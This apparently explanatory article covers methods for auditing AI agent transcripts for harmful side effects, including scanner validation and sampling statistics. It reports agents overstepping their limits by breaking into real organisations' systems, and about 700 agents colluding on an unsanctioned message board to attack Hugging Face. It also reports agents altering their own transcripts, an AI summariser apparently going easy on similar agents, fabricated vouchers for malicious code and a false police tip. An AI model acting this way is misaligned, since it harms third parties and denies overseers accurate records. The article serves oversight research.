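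To check for side effects, a reviewer has to replace the question of whether the agent harmed anything with more specific ones, such as whether it changed a file outside its working folder or submitted a form that the task didn't mention. Reading transcripts first helps the reviewer choose these questions, because people rarely think of every kind of harm in advance.

Dubois and colleagues suggest reading some random transcripts and some that look unusual, such as runs with error messages, runs that nearly reached their length limit, and suspiciously quick successes, where the agent may have found a shortcut. Someone looking for side effects might pay special attention to runs in which a tool failed early, since many of the cases Anthropic reported in October began with an obstacle.

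Simple counts can also show which transcripts to examine. In the UK AI Security Institute's case study, about 30% of one model's transcripts were around 800 messages long. The researchers examined these and found that 95% of the model's messages were refusals, most of which it had entered through the tool for submitting answers. It had called that tool 60,000 times in 710 attempts. This pattern could be noticed without a language model, and a similar count of form submissions per run would probably identify an agent that repeatedly submits a form it should not.

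It helps to start with a scanner that flags too much, because a person can dismiss a false alarm in a few minutes, while a definition that is too narrow can hide an entire type of behaviour. CAISI describes this approach on the website of its parent agency, NIST. It started with "overzealous" reviewers, for example by having a language model flag every internet search, and then reduced the false alarms by reading the flagged transcripts and refining the definition. It also had the model give the numbers of the relevant messages so that a person could check them quickly.

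### A harmless-looking command

Scanners that use fixed rules and scanners that use a language model fail in different ways. Suppose the bookshop asks its agent to publish the weekly sales figures in a folder called `/srv/reports`, and the agent runs this command:

`rsync -a --delete weekly/ /srv/reports/`

This command copies some files, and its `--delete` option also removes everything in the destination that isn't in the source. A reader could mistake it for a simple copy. The shop's accountant keeps three years of tax records in the destination folder. The command deletes them without printing a message, and the agent reports that it has published the figures.

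A rule-based scanner that searches for well-known deletion commands such as `rm` or `DROP TABLE` misses this one. Its developer can add `--delete` to the list, and the scanner will then find every command that contains it, quickly and at almost no cost. However, many people use this option in routine backups to remove outdated files deliberately, so most of the new alerts may be false alarms. The scanner will also still miss an agent that writes its own short program to delete files from the folder.

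A language-model scanner can recognise that the command deletes files, and probably that a short tidying program does too. To recognise the harm, it also needs information showing that the folder contained somebody else's work. Perhaps the agent listed the folder's contents, including the accountant's files, 200 messages earlier. A scanner that reads one message at a time can't connect that list to the command. Scanning the whole transcript at once makes the connection possible, but Dubois and colleagues warn that language models often overlook details in the middle of a long text.

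The UK AI Security Institute found that scanning message by message gave more reliable results than scanning whole transcripts. But its scanners were looking for statements such as "The task can't be solved with the information provided", which can be recognised from a single message. The deleted tax records are harder to detect because the evidence is split between two distant messages. One solution is to give the scanner each command together with the messages around it and a list of the folders that other people use. If neither the transcript nor the list mentions the accountant's files, no scanner can detect the harm, but comparing the folder before and after the run would reveal it.

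It therefore seems sensible to combine the methods. A broad rule can pick out every command that might delete something, a language model can read the context of each one, and a person can read what remains. Dubois and colleagues recommend running several methods side by side and reading the transcripts on which they disagree. The Institute paid about £30 for each statement it scanned for in 90 transcripts of failed runs. At that rate, scanning all 6,390 transcripts would have cost about £2,100 per statement, though this is probably an overestimate because failed runs tend to be the longest.

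### Testing a scanner against human labels

To test a scanner, people label a set of transcripts, ideally without seeing the scanner's verdicts, and then compare the two. A common summary of the result is the F1 score, which combines recall $R$ with precision $P$, the share of flagged cases that are real:

$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P+R}$$

Dubois and colleagues report that their refusal scanner achieved an F1 score of 0.998 on 400 samples when it only had to decide whether the agent refused. It chose the right one of the four categories 99.0% of the time. These figures are excellent, but they are probably a poor guide to how well a scanner for side effects would do, because refusals are fairly easy to recognise. The researcher also labelled the samples without independent raters, which is acceptable, according to the guide, for a fairly objective category like this one.

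While going through the results, the researchers noticed that some agents abandoned a task by claiming it was unsolvable. They added this to the definition of an indirect refusal and compared the scanner with the validation set again. Improving the definition was reasonable, but a validation set used to refine a scanner is no longer an independent test of it. The guide also names GPT-5 as the scanner's model but attributes the scores to Sonnet 4. This matters because the guide itself advises validating a scanner again whenever its model changes.

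A scanner's score also depends on the mix of transcripts in the validation set. Dubois and colleagues advise choosing transcripts so that every category appears, since a random selection may contain few or no examples of a rare behaviour. On a set of 100 harmful and 100 harmless runs, a scanner that flags 95 of the harmful ones and 2 of the harmless ones has a precision of 98% and an F1 score of 0.96. If only 20 runs in 10,000 are harmful, false alarms again far outnumber real cases, and the same scanner's precision falls to 9% and its F1 score to 0.16.

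To estimate recall, someone also has to read transcripts that the scanner did not flag, and the number needed depends on how rare the behaviour is. CAISI had people confirm each case of successful cheating that it reported, but this doesn't show how many cases the tool missed. The UK AI Security Institute spot-checked both flagged and unflagged messages but did not calculate an error rate, and its researchers write that statistical validation would have been better.

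Whether an agent's action was harmful or unauthorised is often a matter of judgement. Dubois and colleagues recommend using several raters for such questions and measuring how often they agree. If the raters can't agree on whether the bookshop's agent had permission to clear the reports folder, there is no correct answer to check the scanner's output against.

### Investigating the attack on Hugging Face

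A much larger and messier case for these methods arose in July 2026. OpenAI was running tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a benchmark in which an agent has to break into a program through one specified weakness. This is impossible for perhaps 30 to 40% of the programs. The agents had no permission to communicate, but about 1,200 of them exchanged messages on an improvised message board. Around 700 went on to attack Hugging Face, apparently to learn how the benchmark would score them.

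Three researchers from METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that study the risks of AI, spent six days at OpenAI's offices trying to establish what the agents had done and why. They worked mainly from about 1,300 transcripts, which included the agents' chain of thought, and a copy of the message board, which contained over 70,000 messages and files (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*). Most of the transcripts were very long, often millions of tokens (the word fragments that language models process).

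The researchers first had to check whether they had the right transcripts. On their first visit, OpenAI gave them about 80, followed by about 200 more, all picked by searching for signs of the intrusion. To test how complete this collection was, the researchers drew 100 random messages from the board and looked for the transcript in which an agent had written each one. Fifteen of the messages concerned the attack, and the researchers found the transcripts for only three of those. OpenAI later repeated the test with more messages and estimated that the collection contained roughly 30% of the relevant activity, so even a careful reading of it would have missed most of the attack.

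For the third visit, OpenAI used a much simpler rule to choose the 1,196 transcripts it supplied. They came from ExploitGym runs between 7 and 13 July, and each contained the text that marked the agents' messages on the main board. The researchers drew another 100 messages and found the exact action that produced each of 93 of them. For six others, they identified the likely agent but not the action, and they could not trace the last one. They concluded that the agents in their collection were responsible for well over 95% of the activity on the board, but that the transcripts captured only a bit over 90% of it because some ended early or had gaps. Two of the 100 messages fell into such gaps, both from the same agent, which later noted in its reasoning that it was seeing messages it did not remember sending.

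This is a good method because it uses one record to measure what is missing from another. Anthropic's first search for break-ins missed an incident whose transcript was not in the collection, and a similar check against another list of runs might have revealed the gap. The test can't detect an agent that never wrote on the main board. The researchers found that agents had also communicated elsewhere, although their scans suggested this was a small part of the total.

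### When an AI does most of the reading

Three people could not read this much text in six days, so they delegated most of the work to GPT-5.6 Sol, one of OpenAI's publicly available models. Copies of it searched all the transcripts for twelve kinds of behaviour, one kind at a time. They explained what was happening in each relevant passage and rated its importance from 1 to 5. Other copies then read the highest-rated passages and some random ones, and wrote reports. The estimate that 700 agents took part in the attack comes from one of these searches. Another search, for agents that tried to warn a human, found none, though between three and six had briefly considered it.

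Wijk and colleagues also sorted the messages on the board into types such as questions, results and instructions, using fixed rules based mostly on the opening words. About 75,000 entries from the main week matched none of the rules, and the researchers left them unsorted because looser rules might have produced more errors. One rule, for a particular kind of automated message, matched 351 entries, most of which they believe are false positives. They used a language-model classifier with 56 categories to determine which project each message belonged to. It was so bad at distinguishing two of the broader groups that they merged them.

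The researchers checked some of this work thoroughly. The transcripts didn't record when each action took place, so an AI agent wrote software that estimated this from times the agents happened to see, for instance in a reply from a website. To test the estimates, the researchers repeatedly hid one known time and predicted it from its neighbours. Over about 139,000 such tests, the median error was 12 seconds and 99.8% of the predictions were within five minutes, but the worst was off by about nine hours. OpenAI also looked up the exact times of 20 actions, and the estimates were at most a few minutes off. The main weakness of the test is that known times tend to cluster, so it is less informative about long stretches without one.

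For the twelve searches, the researchers relied on reading samples of the results and having other AI agents follow up. They give no recall or false-positive rate based on human labels, so it is hard to know how far the true number of attackers might be from 700. They also did not have time to go through much of the analysis from three of the searches.

The checks the researchers did carry out found various errors. An AI agent left a large amount of data out of one chart, and nobody noticed for some time. Another described nonexistent differences between two sets of transcripts. When the researchers asked for anything interesting in the transcripts, many of the resulting claims were wrong, although the search did find some real conflicts between agents. Kahn (2026) reports in *OpenAI’s reports on its AI agents’ attack on Hugging Face* that Greenblatt later described the AI analysis as "often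 missing key details, wrong", overconfident or very hard to understand.

A more worrying kind of error was misinterpreting what agents had done. One agent had used stolen credentials to propose a malicious change to a private Hugging Face project, with a misleading description. The AI agent that summarised this did not make clear that it was malicious and deceptive. When the researchers asked a second AI agent to review the case, it suggested that the summary might have made the behaviour sound too serious, partly because the other agents on the board had approved of it. According to Wijk and colleagues, GPT-5.6 Sol often adopted the point of view of the agent whose transcript it was reading.

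This would be a problem with any model, but GPT-5.6 Sol had also taken part in the incident. About 5% of the agents involved were copies of it, and almost all the rest were copies of an unreleased OpenAI model. Dubois and colleagues note that language models sometimes favour their own outputs or those of similar models, which may explain its leniency. The model had also cooperated with other agents in activity that it knew nobody wanted, and the researchers considered the worse possibility that reading about this cooperation made it more likely to cover for them. The researchers did not catch it lying, but they are not confident that they would have noticed if it had.

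A misleading summary is especially harmful when it determines what people read next. The researchers read many messages and parts of many transcripts, but an AI agent had usually selected those parts. If the agent classified an episode as harmless, the researchers might never have seen it. They also read some randomly chosen passages, which helps, but a small random sample is unlikely to include a rare and serious act. As a further safeguard, a model from another developer could read the same transcripts, and people could examine the disagreements. This would be less effective against errors that both models make.

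Wijk and colleagues believe that a reasonable human researcher with the same instructions and enough time would have avoided most of the mistakes, but they also say the investigation would have been impossible without AI in the time available. The investigation used roughly $400,000 worth of computing, which OpenAI provided for free, and produced well over a thousand pages of analysis. Investigators have much less reason to accept these risks for a smaller incident, where people can read every relevant transcript.

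### Can the transcript itself be wrong?

Transcripts can be inaccurate as well as misread. Agents had altered roughly 7% of the transcripts that Wijk and colleagues examined, leaving them inaccurate in places, although all the alterations found were small. Most of the transcripts also lacked some of the agent's activity for ordinary technical reasons.

Validating a scanner against human labels measures how well it reads a transcript, but can't show that the events in the transcript took place, because the people who label it read the same text. If a false passage makes a harmful run look harmless, both the labelers and the scanner will call it harmless, and the scanner's answer will count as correct.

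An investigator therefore needs to check the transcript against a record that the agent cannot write to. For the bookshop, this might be a log on a separate machine that accepts new entries but doesn't allow changes to old ones. If the transcript contains a copy command and the log contains a deletion at the same moment, the investigator knows to look more closely. In the Philadelphia case, the police had their own copy of the false tip, which Haiku could not change after submitting the form.

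After a serious intrusion, it can be hard to find a record that the agents could not have altered. The message board was useful for finding missing transcripts, but the agents had written it themselves. OpenAI also copied the board on 20 July, after agents had gained administrator rights over the system that stored it. The researchers think it unlikely that the agents changed the board in any important way, but could not rule it out. Hugging Face's account is a better check in one respect, because the agents did not write it. The company says that it cut the agents off on 13 July, which matches the transcripts. However, the agents had also run their own programs on Hugging Face's servers, so an investigator would have to find out which of the company's logs the agents could not have altered.

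Even a trustworthy log can confirm only part of a transcript. It can show that an agent sent a request at 3:12 p.m., but not that the agent sent it for the reasons given in the transcript. A mismatch between the two also doesn't always mean that the agent altered something. An interruption can leave an entry missing, and an action that seems to come too early may only have a badly estimated time.

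### The limits that OpenAI set

The investigation covered seven questions that the researchers had agreed with OpenAI, and OpenAI chose the dates. Nearly all the transcripts came from 7 to 13 July. Earlier incidents during training were out of scope, as was the agents' later intrusion into OpenAI's own systems. The researchers did not investigate whether the agents had used the same message board to attack other targets. That omission is probably the biggest gap for determining the runs' side effects, because the report covers the harm to one victim and can't support an estimate of the total.

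Kahn lists other objections to the arrangement. The researchers had only six days on site, and OpenAI had not preserved about 10% of the records of agent activity. They also had no access to the unreleased model behind most of the attack, so they couldn't rerun it under different conditions to see what had led it to act as it did. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network said the public would be furious if a plane manufacturer limited a crash investigation like this. Kahn concludes that a regulator should have the power to investigate such incidents and compel companies to hand over evidence.

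OpenAI could also remove any non-public information from the report except the basic terms of the arrangement. It limited direct quotations from the agents' reasoning to 30, and the researchers had to paraphrase the rest.

The report, which appeared before Kahn's article, answers some of these points. Wijk and colleagues explain that OpenAI first planned a single two-day visit and then invited them back twice, with more data each time. They write that, except where they say otherwise, OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions. They took no payment apart from the free computing. OpenAI told them that it had shut down the unreleased model after the incident and that its own researchers couldn't use it either. They consider the investigation an excellent precedent and think involving outsiders this early is valuable.

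They also acknowledge worrying that a harsh report might discourage companies from inviting outside investigators in future. They say this affected some of their drafting and redaction decisions, although they stand by their substantive conclusions. They deserve credit for disclosing this, but it also supports Kahn's argument, since investigators with a legal right to the evidence would have less reason to worry about being invited back.

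The return visits improved the findings. Until the third one, the researchers thought a label that appeared throughout the messages referred to a phase of a project. It was actually the name of an agent that had organised much of the work. They corrected this mistake only because OpenAI chose to invite them back.

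## How many runs must be checked, and what does finding nothing show?

An investigator who can't read every transcript has to decide how many to read, and what to conclude if none contains harm. Both decisions depend on how rare the harm is, which is usually what the investigator is trying to find out. Anthropic's search of its own security tests in July 2026 is a useful example because the company searched a large collection and published the count.

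Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that a review of 141,006 runs found three incidents in which a Claude model broke into an organisation's real systems. Six runs caused these incidents. Four were attempts at the same test and attacked the same company, and each of the other two attacked a different organisation.

By 30 July, Anthropic had reached two of the three organisations. Neither had noticed the activity, so waiting for complaints would not have been enough.

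### How large a random sample would have been enough?

Suppose that Anthropic had instead picked $n$ of its $N = 141{,}006$ runs at random and had people read them, and that these people never overlooked a harmful run. Each run would have a chance of $f = n/N$ of being in the sample. All six harmful runs would stay outside it with a probability of about $(1-f)^6$, so

$$P(\text{at least one harmful run}) \approx 1-(1-f)^6$$

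For a sample of 1,000 runs, $f$ is 0.0071, and the chance of including at least one of the six harmful runs is 0.042. At 10,000 words per transcript, one person would need about four months to read that sample. For a 95% chance, $1-f$ must equal $0.05^{1/6}$, or 0.607, so $f$ must be 0.393, which is about 55,000 runs.

A single harmful run would reveal that something was wrong, and Anthropic could then look for similar ones. But each incident had its own victim, and Anthropic can't notify a victim it doesn't know about. To touch all three incidents, the sample has to include both of the single runs and at least one of the group of four:

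$$P(\text{all three incidents}) \approx f^2\left[1-(1-f)^4\right]$$

This reaches 95% when $f$ is about 0.975, or about 137,000 runs, which is nearly the whole collection.

| Runs read | Chance of at least one harmful run | Chance of touching all three incidents |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1,000 | 4% | about 1 in 700,000 |
| 10,000 | 36% | 0.1% |
| 55,500 | 95% | 13% |
| 100,000 | 99.9% | 50% |
| 137,500 | over 99.9% | 95% |

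These figures all assume perfect detection. For a scanner with 90% recall, $f$ would have to be multiplied by 0.9 throughout. Even if the scanner examined every run, it would flag all three incidents only about 73% of the time, assuming that it misses runs independently of each other.

### What a clean sample rules out

Now suppose the readers check $n$ random runs and find no harm. If the true share of harmful runs is $p$, a clean sample like this has a probability of $(1-p)^n$. The investigator can look for the value of $p$ at which that probability falls to 5%:

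$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \;\Rightarrow\; n\ln(1-p) = \ln 0.05 \approx -3 \;\Rightarrow\; p \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

The last step uses the fact that $\ln(1-p)$ is close to $-p$ when $p$ is small. Statisticians call the result the *rule of three*. If an investigator finds no cases in $n$ runs, the rate is below about $3/n$ with 95% confidence. This confidence level means that if the true rate were $3/n$ or higher, at most about 5% of such samples would contain no cases. It isn't the probability that this particular collection is safe, which also depends on what the investigator had reason to believe beforehand.

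A clean sample of 1,000 runs therefore puts the rate below 0.3%. A collection the size of Anthropic's could still contain up to about 420 harmful runs, seventy times as many as the company found.

The rule assumes an endless supply of runs. Under that assumption, it takes about 70,000 clean runs to bring the limit down to 6 in 141,006, compared with 55,000 in the earlier calculation. The earlier figure is lower because reading a large part of a fixed collection leaves fewer unread runs that could be harmful. The larger figure is the appropriate one for predicting future runs.

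The limit also has to allow for missed cases. If the check has recall $r$, a random run is both harmful and flagged with probability $pr$. Putting $pr$ in place of $p$ gives

$$p \approx \frac{3}{n \times r}$$

With 90% recall, the limit for 1,000 clean runs rises from 0.3% to 0.33%, and with 50% recall it rises to 0.6%. Recall is an estimate, often from very few cases. A scanner that found 18 of 20 known cases has a measured recall of 90%, but the 95% interval runs from about 68% to 99%. At 68%, the limit is 0.44%. If a scanner can't recognise a kind of harm, such as false tips to the police when it searches only for break-ins, its recall for that harm is zero and the formula gives no limit, however many runs it checks.

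Small samples give imprecise estimates even when they contain cases. In their investigation of the Hugging Face attack, Wijk and colleagues traced the source of the work done by 30 random agents from the message board. Nine of them, or 30%, had at some point received assignments that originated with a single coordinating agent. The exact 95% interval runs from about 15% to 49%, or 180 to 590 of the roughly 1,200 agents on the board. The sample supports the claim that the coordinator had a wide influence, but not a precise estimate of how many agents it reached. Sampling 120 agents would narrow the interval by roughly half, to between 22% and 39% if the share stayed the same. The sample also came only from agents that had used the board, so the 30% doesn't apply to the tens of thousands that OpenAI launched.

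### The batch that was not on the list

In August, while assembling transcripts for METR to review, Anthropic came across a set from other tests that also had internet access. It scanned them and found a fourth incident, involving an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. This incident was from January, whereas the July report had dated the earliest incidents to April.

Anthropic had left this batch out of its first search, as SecurityWeek's *Widened Scan Turns Up Fourth Rogue Claude Cyber Incident* also reports. Infosecurity Magazine's account, however, sounds as if the search had covered the transcript and overlooked it.

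The two mistakes have different remedies. A scanner with higher recall might have found the transcript if the search had overlooked it, but the transcript was outside the *sampling frame*, the list of runs available to sample or search. For a run outside the frame, $f$ is zero whatever the value of $n$, so even a careful reading of all 141,006 transcripts would not have found the fourth incident.

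The frame was probably hard to draw up. Anthropic was looking for runs in which Claude could have reached the internet, but neither it nor Irregular, the company that ran the test environments, had known that these environments were connected. Listing the risky runs requires knowing which environments were connected, and not knowing this led to the incidents. It seems safer to start from a record that every run leaves, whether or not anyone considers it risky, such as the log of computing time, and to check that each entry has a transcript.

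Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts, roughly 3,400 times as many as before. These transcripts included training environments, many tests unrelated to hacking, and the logs of subagents, which are agents started by another agent to do part of its work. The first stage flagged 9.2 million transcripts, or about 2%, for signs of internet access such as public network addresses, and Claude reviewed those in a second stage. The search found the four known incidents again and no others of similar or worse severity.

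Two stages are needed because of false alarms. In the original collection, a scanner with 90% recall and a false-positive rate of 0.1% would correctly flag about 5 of the 6 harmful runs and wrongly flag about 141 others. People can read 146 transcripts, even if only about one in 27 is harmful. At the same false-positive rate, 481 million transcripts would produce about 481,000 false alarms. A first stage that costs little to run removes most of the harmless transcripts before the more expensive second stage begins, but the second stage can't recover harmful transcripts that the first discards. If each stage finds 95% of the harmful transcripts it receives, the two together find only about 90%.

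The search found all four known incidents, which is encouraging but a weak test of recall. By the same reasoning as the rule of three, a search with only 47% recall would find all four about 5% of the time. Anthropic also knew about these incidents when it designed the search, and all four came from tests by the same partner, so they may be easier to find than an unfamiliar kind of harm.

The result applies only above a certain severity. A month later, Anthropic published milder cases, such as the Philadelphia tip, which the September statement had not ruled out. The frame also did not contain everything Claude had done. Anthropic's assessment leaves out a serious incident that the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) had found in its own tests of Claude Mythos 5.

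### Runs that resemble one another

Four of the six harmful runs in the first search were attempts at the same test. The fictional company in that test shared its name with a real website, and the environment was connected to the internet by mistake. Every agent that attempted the test faced these conditions, so finding one harmful run made it more likely that others were harmful too.

If an investigator picks runs at random from the 141,006 and only wants to know what share of those runs is harmful, the rule of three works however similar the runs are. Similarity matters when the runs came in groups and the investigator wants to draw conclusions about new tasks. Suppose a company has checked 1,000 runs, with ten attempts at each of 100 tasks. If all ten attempts at a task always turn out the same way, the company would have learned as much from checking one attempt at each task.

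Statisticians usually express this as an effective sample size:

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1+(m-1)\rho}$$

Here $m$ is the number of runs per task, and $\rho$ measures how closely the outcomes of runs on the same task agree, from 0 if they are unrelated to 1 if they are identical. With ten runs per task and $\rho = 0.5$, the 1,000 runs give about as much information as 182 independent runs. If all 1,000 were harmless, the limit for new tasks would be roughly 1.6% instead of 0.3%. The investigator cannot estimate $\rho$ from a sample with no harmful runs, because every run had the same outcome. They have to take it from other data or assume the worst case, $\rho = 1$, which here gives a limit of 3%.

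### Choosing which runs to read

If harm comes in clusters, it makes sense to sample by environment. Suppose Anthropic's runs came from 1,000 environments, and one of those environments had only ten runs. A random sample of 5,000 runs would have only about a 30% chance of including any of those ten. Taking five runs from each environment would also give a sample of 5,000, but it would always include five of the ten.

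Sampling by environment also helps find faults like Anthropic's, because the open connection was presumably there in every run of an affected test, whether or not the agent did any harm with it. An engineer who tried to reach the internet once from each environment might have found the fault without reading any transcripts. Anthropic writes that carefully checking all the routes to the internet before the tests began would have helped reveal the problem sooner.

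Investigators can also read a larger share of the runs that seem risky, such as those in which a tool failed early, and correct for this afterwards. Each harmful run in the sample is weighted by one divided by its chance of selection. Suppose 1,000 of 10,000 runs seem risky. The investigator reads 500 of these and 100 of the 9,000 ordinary ones, and finds ten harmful runs, all in the risky group. Each risky run had a 1 in 2 chance of selection, so the ten represent 20, and the estimated rate is 20 in 10,000, or 0.2%. Dividing ten by the 600 runs read would wrongly give 1.7%, more than eight times as high.

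The estimate is weakest for the ordinary group. By the rule of three, 100 clean runs are consistent with a rate of up to 3%, or 270 harmful runs among the 9,000. A single harmful run in that sample would have counted as 90 and dominated the estimate. Concentrating on risky runs is a good way to find cases, but estimating the total also requires spending a fair amount of time on runs that look ordinary.

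To estimate how many cases remain undiscovered, an investigator can compare two searches. Ecologists use this method, *capture-recapture*, to count fish: they mark some, release them, and see how many of a second catch have marks. If one search finds $n_1$ cases, another finds $n_2$, and $m$ cases appear in both, then the second search has found a share $m/n_1$ of the first search's cases. If it finds the same share of all cases, the total is

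$$\hat{N} = \frac{n_1 n_2}{m}$$

Suppose a rule-based scanner finds 30 harmful runs, a language model finds 24, and 18 appear on both lists. The estimated total is 40. Together, the searches found 36 different runs, so about four remain undetected.

This works only if runs found by the first search are no more likely than others to turn up in the second. In practice, both searches tend to find the obvious cases, which makes the overlap too large and the estimate too low. Two language models from the same developer would be a particularly poor pair of searchers. Anthropic's first search found three incidents and its second found the same three plus one more, so the formula gives a total of four. That estimate is almost worthless, because the numbers are tiny, Anthropic knew all four cases before the second search, and the first search could not have found the fourth. The method would be more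 informative if someone who hadn't seen the results did the second search on the same list of runs.

### OpenAI's search through old logs

OpenAI is conducting a much larger review of its agents' past actions. Reuters' *OpenAI alerts more than 100 groups about rogue AI agent activity* reports that the review covers roughly 50 petabytes (50 million gigabytes) of data and that the company expects it to take months. By the latest count, OpenAI had notified more than 100 organisations by 26 September, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI's rogue AI problem grows as more than 100 organizations receive warnings* (2026).

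This total can't be converted into a rate or meaningfully compared with Anthropic's four incidents. It counts organisations, and one run can affect several of them, while around 700 agents attacked Hugging Face alone. A rate would also require the number of runs reviewed, but the 50 petabytes of data could contain almost any number. The count will probably rise as the review continues, even if the agents have done nothing new.

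The order of the review makes extrapolation harder still. OpenAI told ITPro (*OpenAI and Anthropic admit rogue AI agents did more than first thought*) that it prioritises cases by severity and type of impact on third parties, though it is also examining minor abuse such as spam. Suppose 1,000 batches of logs contain 80 harmful episodes, and reviewers choose the first 100 batches well enough to find 60 of them. Someone who assumed that the remaining batches were similar would expect 600 episodes in total.

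This order is still sensible because the people with the most serious losses, who most need to change passwords or restore data, hear first. It also gives some weight to OpenAI's statement that it has found nothing else as severe as the Hugging Face attack, since reviewers should have found such a severe case early. How much weight depends on whether reviewers can tell how severe an episode is before they study it. An agent that quietly copied a valuable file might leave fewer signs than one that filled a website with spam, so its logs could be among the last reviewed.

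Outside findings could provide a check on this review. ITPro describes a Reuters report that six outside investigators had found ten further websites where OpenAI's agents left messages. If OpenAI disclosed how many of the ten were already on its own list at the time, outsiders could roughly estimate how complete that list was, at least for this mild kind of abuse.

### Ten runs out of 122

AISI found a far higher rate in a much smaller set of runs. On 28 July, its security team noticed unusual traffic leaving its research systems during a cybersecurity test. Staff stopped the runs within an hour, then reviewed all 122 using automated scans and expert reading. AISI's *Incident Report* lists 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of the runs. In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and invented people to vouch for it.

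AISI's ten out of 122 is 8.2%, with a 95% interval of roughly 4% to 15%. Anthropic's figure of six in 141,006 is about 1,900 times lower, though both concern agents working on hacking challenges. But Anthropic counted only successful break-ins, while AISI also counted failed attempts. AISI also deliberately gave its agents internet access, whereas Anthropic's runs were ones in which Claude could have obtained access but may often not have done so.

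Even within AISI's test, a single rate is misleading, because the runs involved seven models. Of the 19 actions, 17 came from Claude Mythos 5 and the other two from a single run of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. The numbers of runs with unsanctioned actions follow from this:

| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Share | 95% interval |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 21% | about 10% to 36% |
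| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 3% | about 0.1% to 15% |
| Five other models together | 44 | 0 | 0% | up to about 7% (one-sided) |

If Mythos 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol had the same underlying rate and the runs were independent, a split at least this unfavourable to Mythos 5 would occur only about 2% of the time. But the runs were not independent, because one agent left public messages that later agents found and used. In them, it offered to cooperate with other agents on the same challenge and explained how to reuse its accounts. AISI writes that the 19 actions clustered into a few connected behaviours and came mainly from one sustained effort by one agent. Depending on what one counts, there were 19 cases, ten, or only a handful, and the intervals above are probably too narrow.

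The conditions also matter a great deal. AISI had switched off the filters with which developers normally block hacking. The task was hard, and in some runs a faulty prompt led the agent to believe that it couldn't succeed without going beyond the task. Nobody had told the agents not to deceive people. AISI says that it can't yet tell how likely such behaviour is elsewhere. The reason is easy to see if the overall rate is written as a sum over the conditions $c$ in which agents work:

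$$P(\text{harm}) = \sum_c P(c)\,P(\text{harm}\mid c)$$

AISI's result estimates $P(\text{harm}\mid c)$ for one unusual $c$. That condition is rare in ordinary use, so it contributes little to the sum, and the test doesn't measure the other terms. More runs of the same test would narrow the interval around 8.2% but wouldn't make the figure more relevant to an agent that edits a shop's database. The result does show that such behaviour is possible, but a single confirmed case would have been enough to show this.

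### Estimating rates that are too low to observe

A developer may want to know the rate of a harm that has never appeared in testing, because customers will start far more runs than the developer can test. After 10,000 clean test runs, the rule of three still allows a rate of up to 0.03%, which would be 3,000 harmful runs in ten million. Some methods try to do better by making stronger assumptions.

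*Importance sampling* extends the idea of reading more of the risky runs. Instead of drawing inputs $x$ from their normal distribution $p(x)$, the researcher draws them from another distribution $q(x)$ that makes the harm more common, and corrects for the difference. If $h(x)$ is 1 when an input leads to harm and 0 otherwise, then

$$P(\text{harm}) = \mathbb{E}_{x\sim p}\left[h(x)\right] = \mathbb{E}_{x\sim q}\left[h(x)\,\frac{p(x)}{q(x)}\right]$$

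Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, tested ways to estimate how often a very small language model, with one to four layers, would pick a particular rare token as its top choice for the next token. The true rates, which they measured with about four billion samples, lay between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in a billion. Each method had to estimate these rates using the model only about 65,000 times. Importance sampling was the most accurate. A second approach fits a probability distribution to the model's internal numbers and estimates the rate from the distribution's tail, so it doesn't need to find a single example of the rare output. It was less accurate than importance sampling but more accurate than ordinary sampling.

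These conditions differ greatly from those an agent faces on the web. Wu and Hilton knew the exact probability of every input, but nobody can write down $p(x)$ for the websites, error messages and instructions that an agent will meet. The behaviour they looked for was also a single token, which a program can check instantly. If $q$ never produces the kind of input that causes the harm, the estimate will be too low, and the error will not be visible in the results.

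In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) take a different approach, based on the observation that some requests are much more likely than others to produce bad behaviour. For each request, they estimate the probability $p$ that the model misbehaves in a single answer. They then track how the highest of these probabilities grow as they include more requests. To extrapolate, they convert $p$ to $\psi = -\ln(-\ln p)$, because the logarithm of the share of requests above a given $\psi$ tends to follow a straight line at high $\psi$. They fit a line to the worst requests in a small test and use it to predict the highest probabilities in a larger set.

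Suppose a developer runs 1,000 tasks 100 times each. The worst 1 in 100 tasks lead to harm in at least 1% of attempts, and the worst 1 in 1,000 in at least 10%. The line through these two points on the converted scale predicts at least 32% for the worst 1 in 10,000 and 56% for the worst 1 in 100,000. A company whose customers give the agent 100,000 different tasks should expect about one on which it causes harm in more than half of attempts, although the developer saw no task close to that rate in testing.

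Jones and colleagues found that such forecasts could work for up to a thousand times as many requests as they had tested, including requests that led a model to help with dangerous chemistry or to seek power. The method assumes that customers' requests come from the same distribution as the test requests and that the line stays straight. It also needs good estimates of $p$. One harmful run in 100 attempts gives an estimate of 1%, but the 95% confidence interval is about 0.03% to 5%, so a line fitted to such estimates could be badly off. The method also can't be used to predict harm from a new source. For example, a thousand tasks in properly sealed environments would provide no evidence about what happens in one that somebody has connected to the internet by mistake.

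A third method splits a rare harm into steps that are each less rare. Suppose the agent finds an open route to the internet in 1 of every 1,000 runs. The investigator replays such a run 100 times from that point, giving the agent everything it had seen so far, and 30 of the replays end in an attack. The estimated rate of attacks is 0.001 × 0.3, or 3 in 10,000. Observing three attacks directly would take about 10,000 full runs, and the runs in Anthropic's four incidents lasted between 10 and 34 hours each.

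Replays can also correct a false impression from a single run. In one of Anthropic's incidents, the agent stopped its attack when it realised that the target was real. When Anthropic replayed that run, the agent continued the attack in most of the replays, so the original run may have been lucky, and it would have misled an investigator who took it as evidence that this model stops in time. The replays have to take place in a copy of the environment to avoid further attacks on a real company, and an agent may act differently if it notices that it is in a copy. The first factor, the 1 in 1,000, still has to come from the archive, so missing runs can distort this estimate too.

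## Can outsiders work out what agents did from traces on public websites?

Investigators outside an AI company rarely have an archive of agent runs to search, sample or replay, but they may find traces that agents leave on other people's websites, such as edits, messages and server log entries. In 2026, outside researchers used such traces to uncover weeks of undisclosed agent activity and to show fairly convincingly which company was behind it. They learned much less about why the agents behaved as they did.

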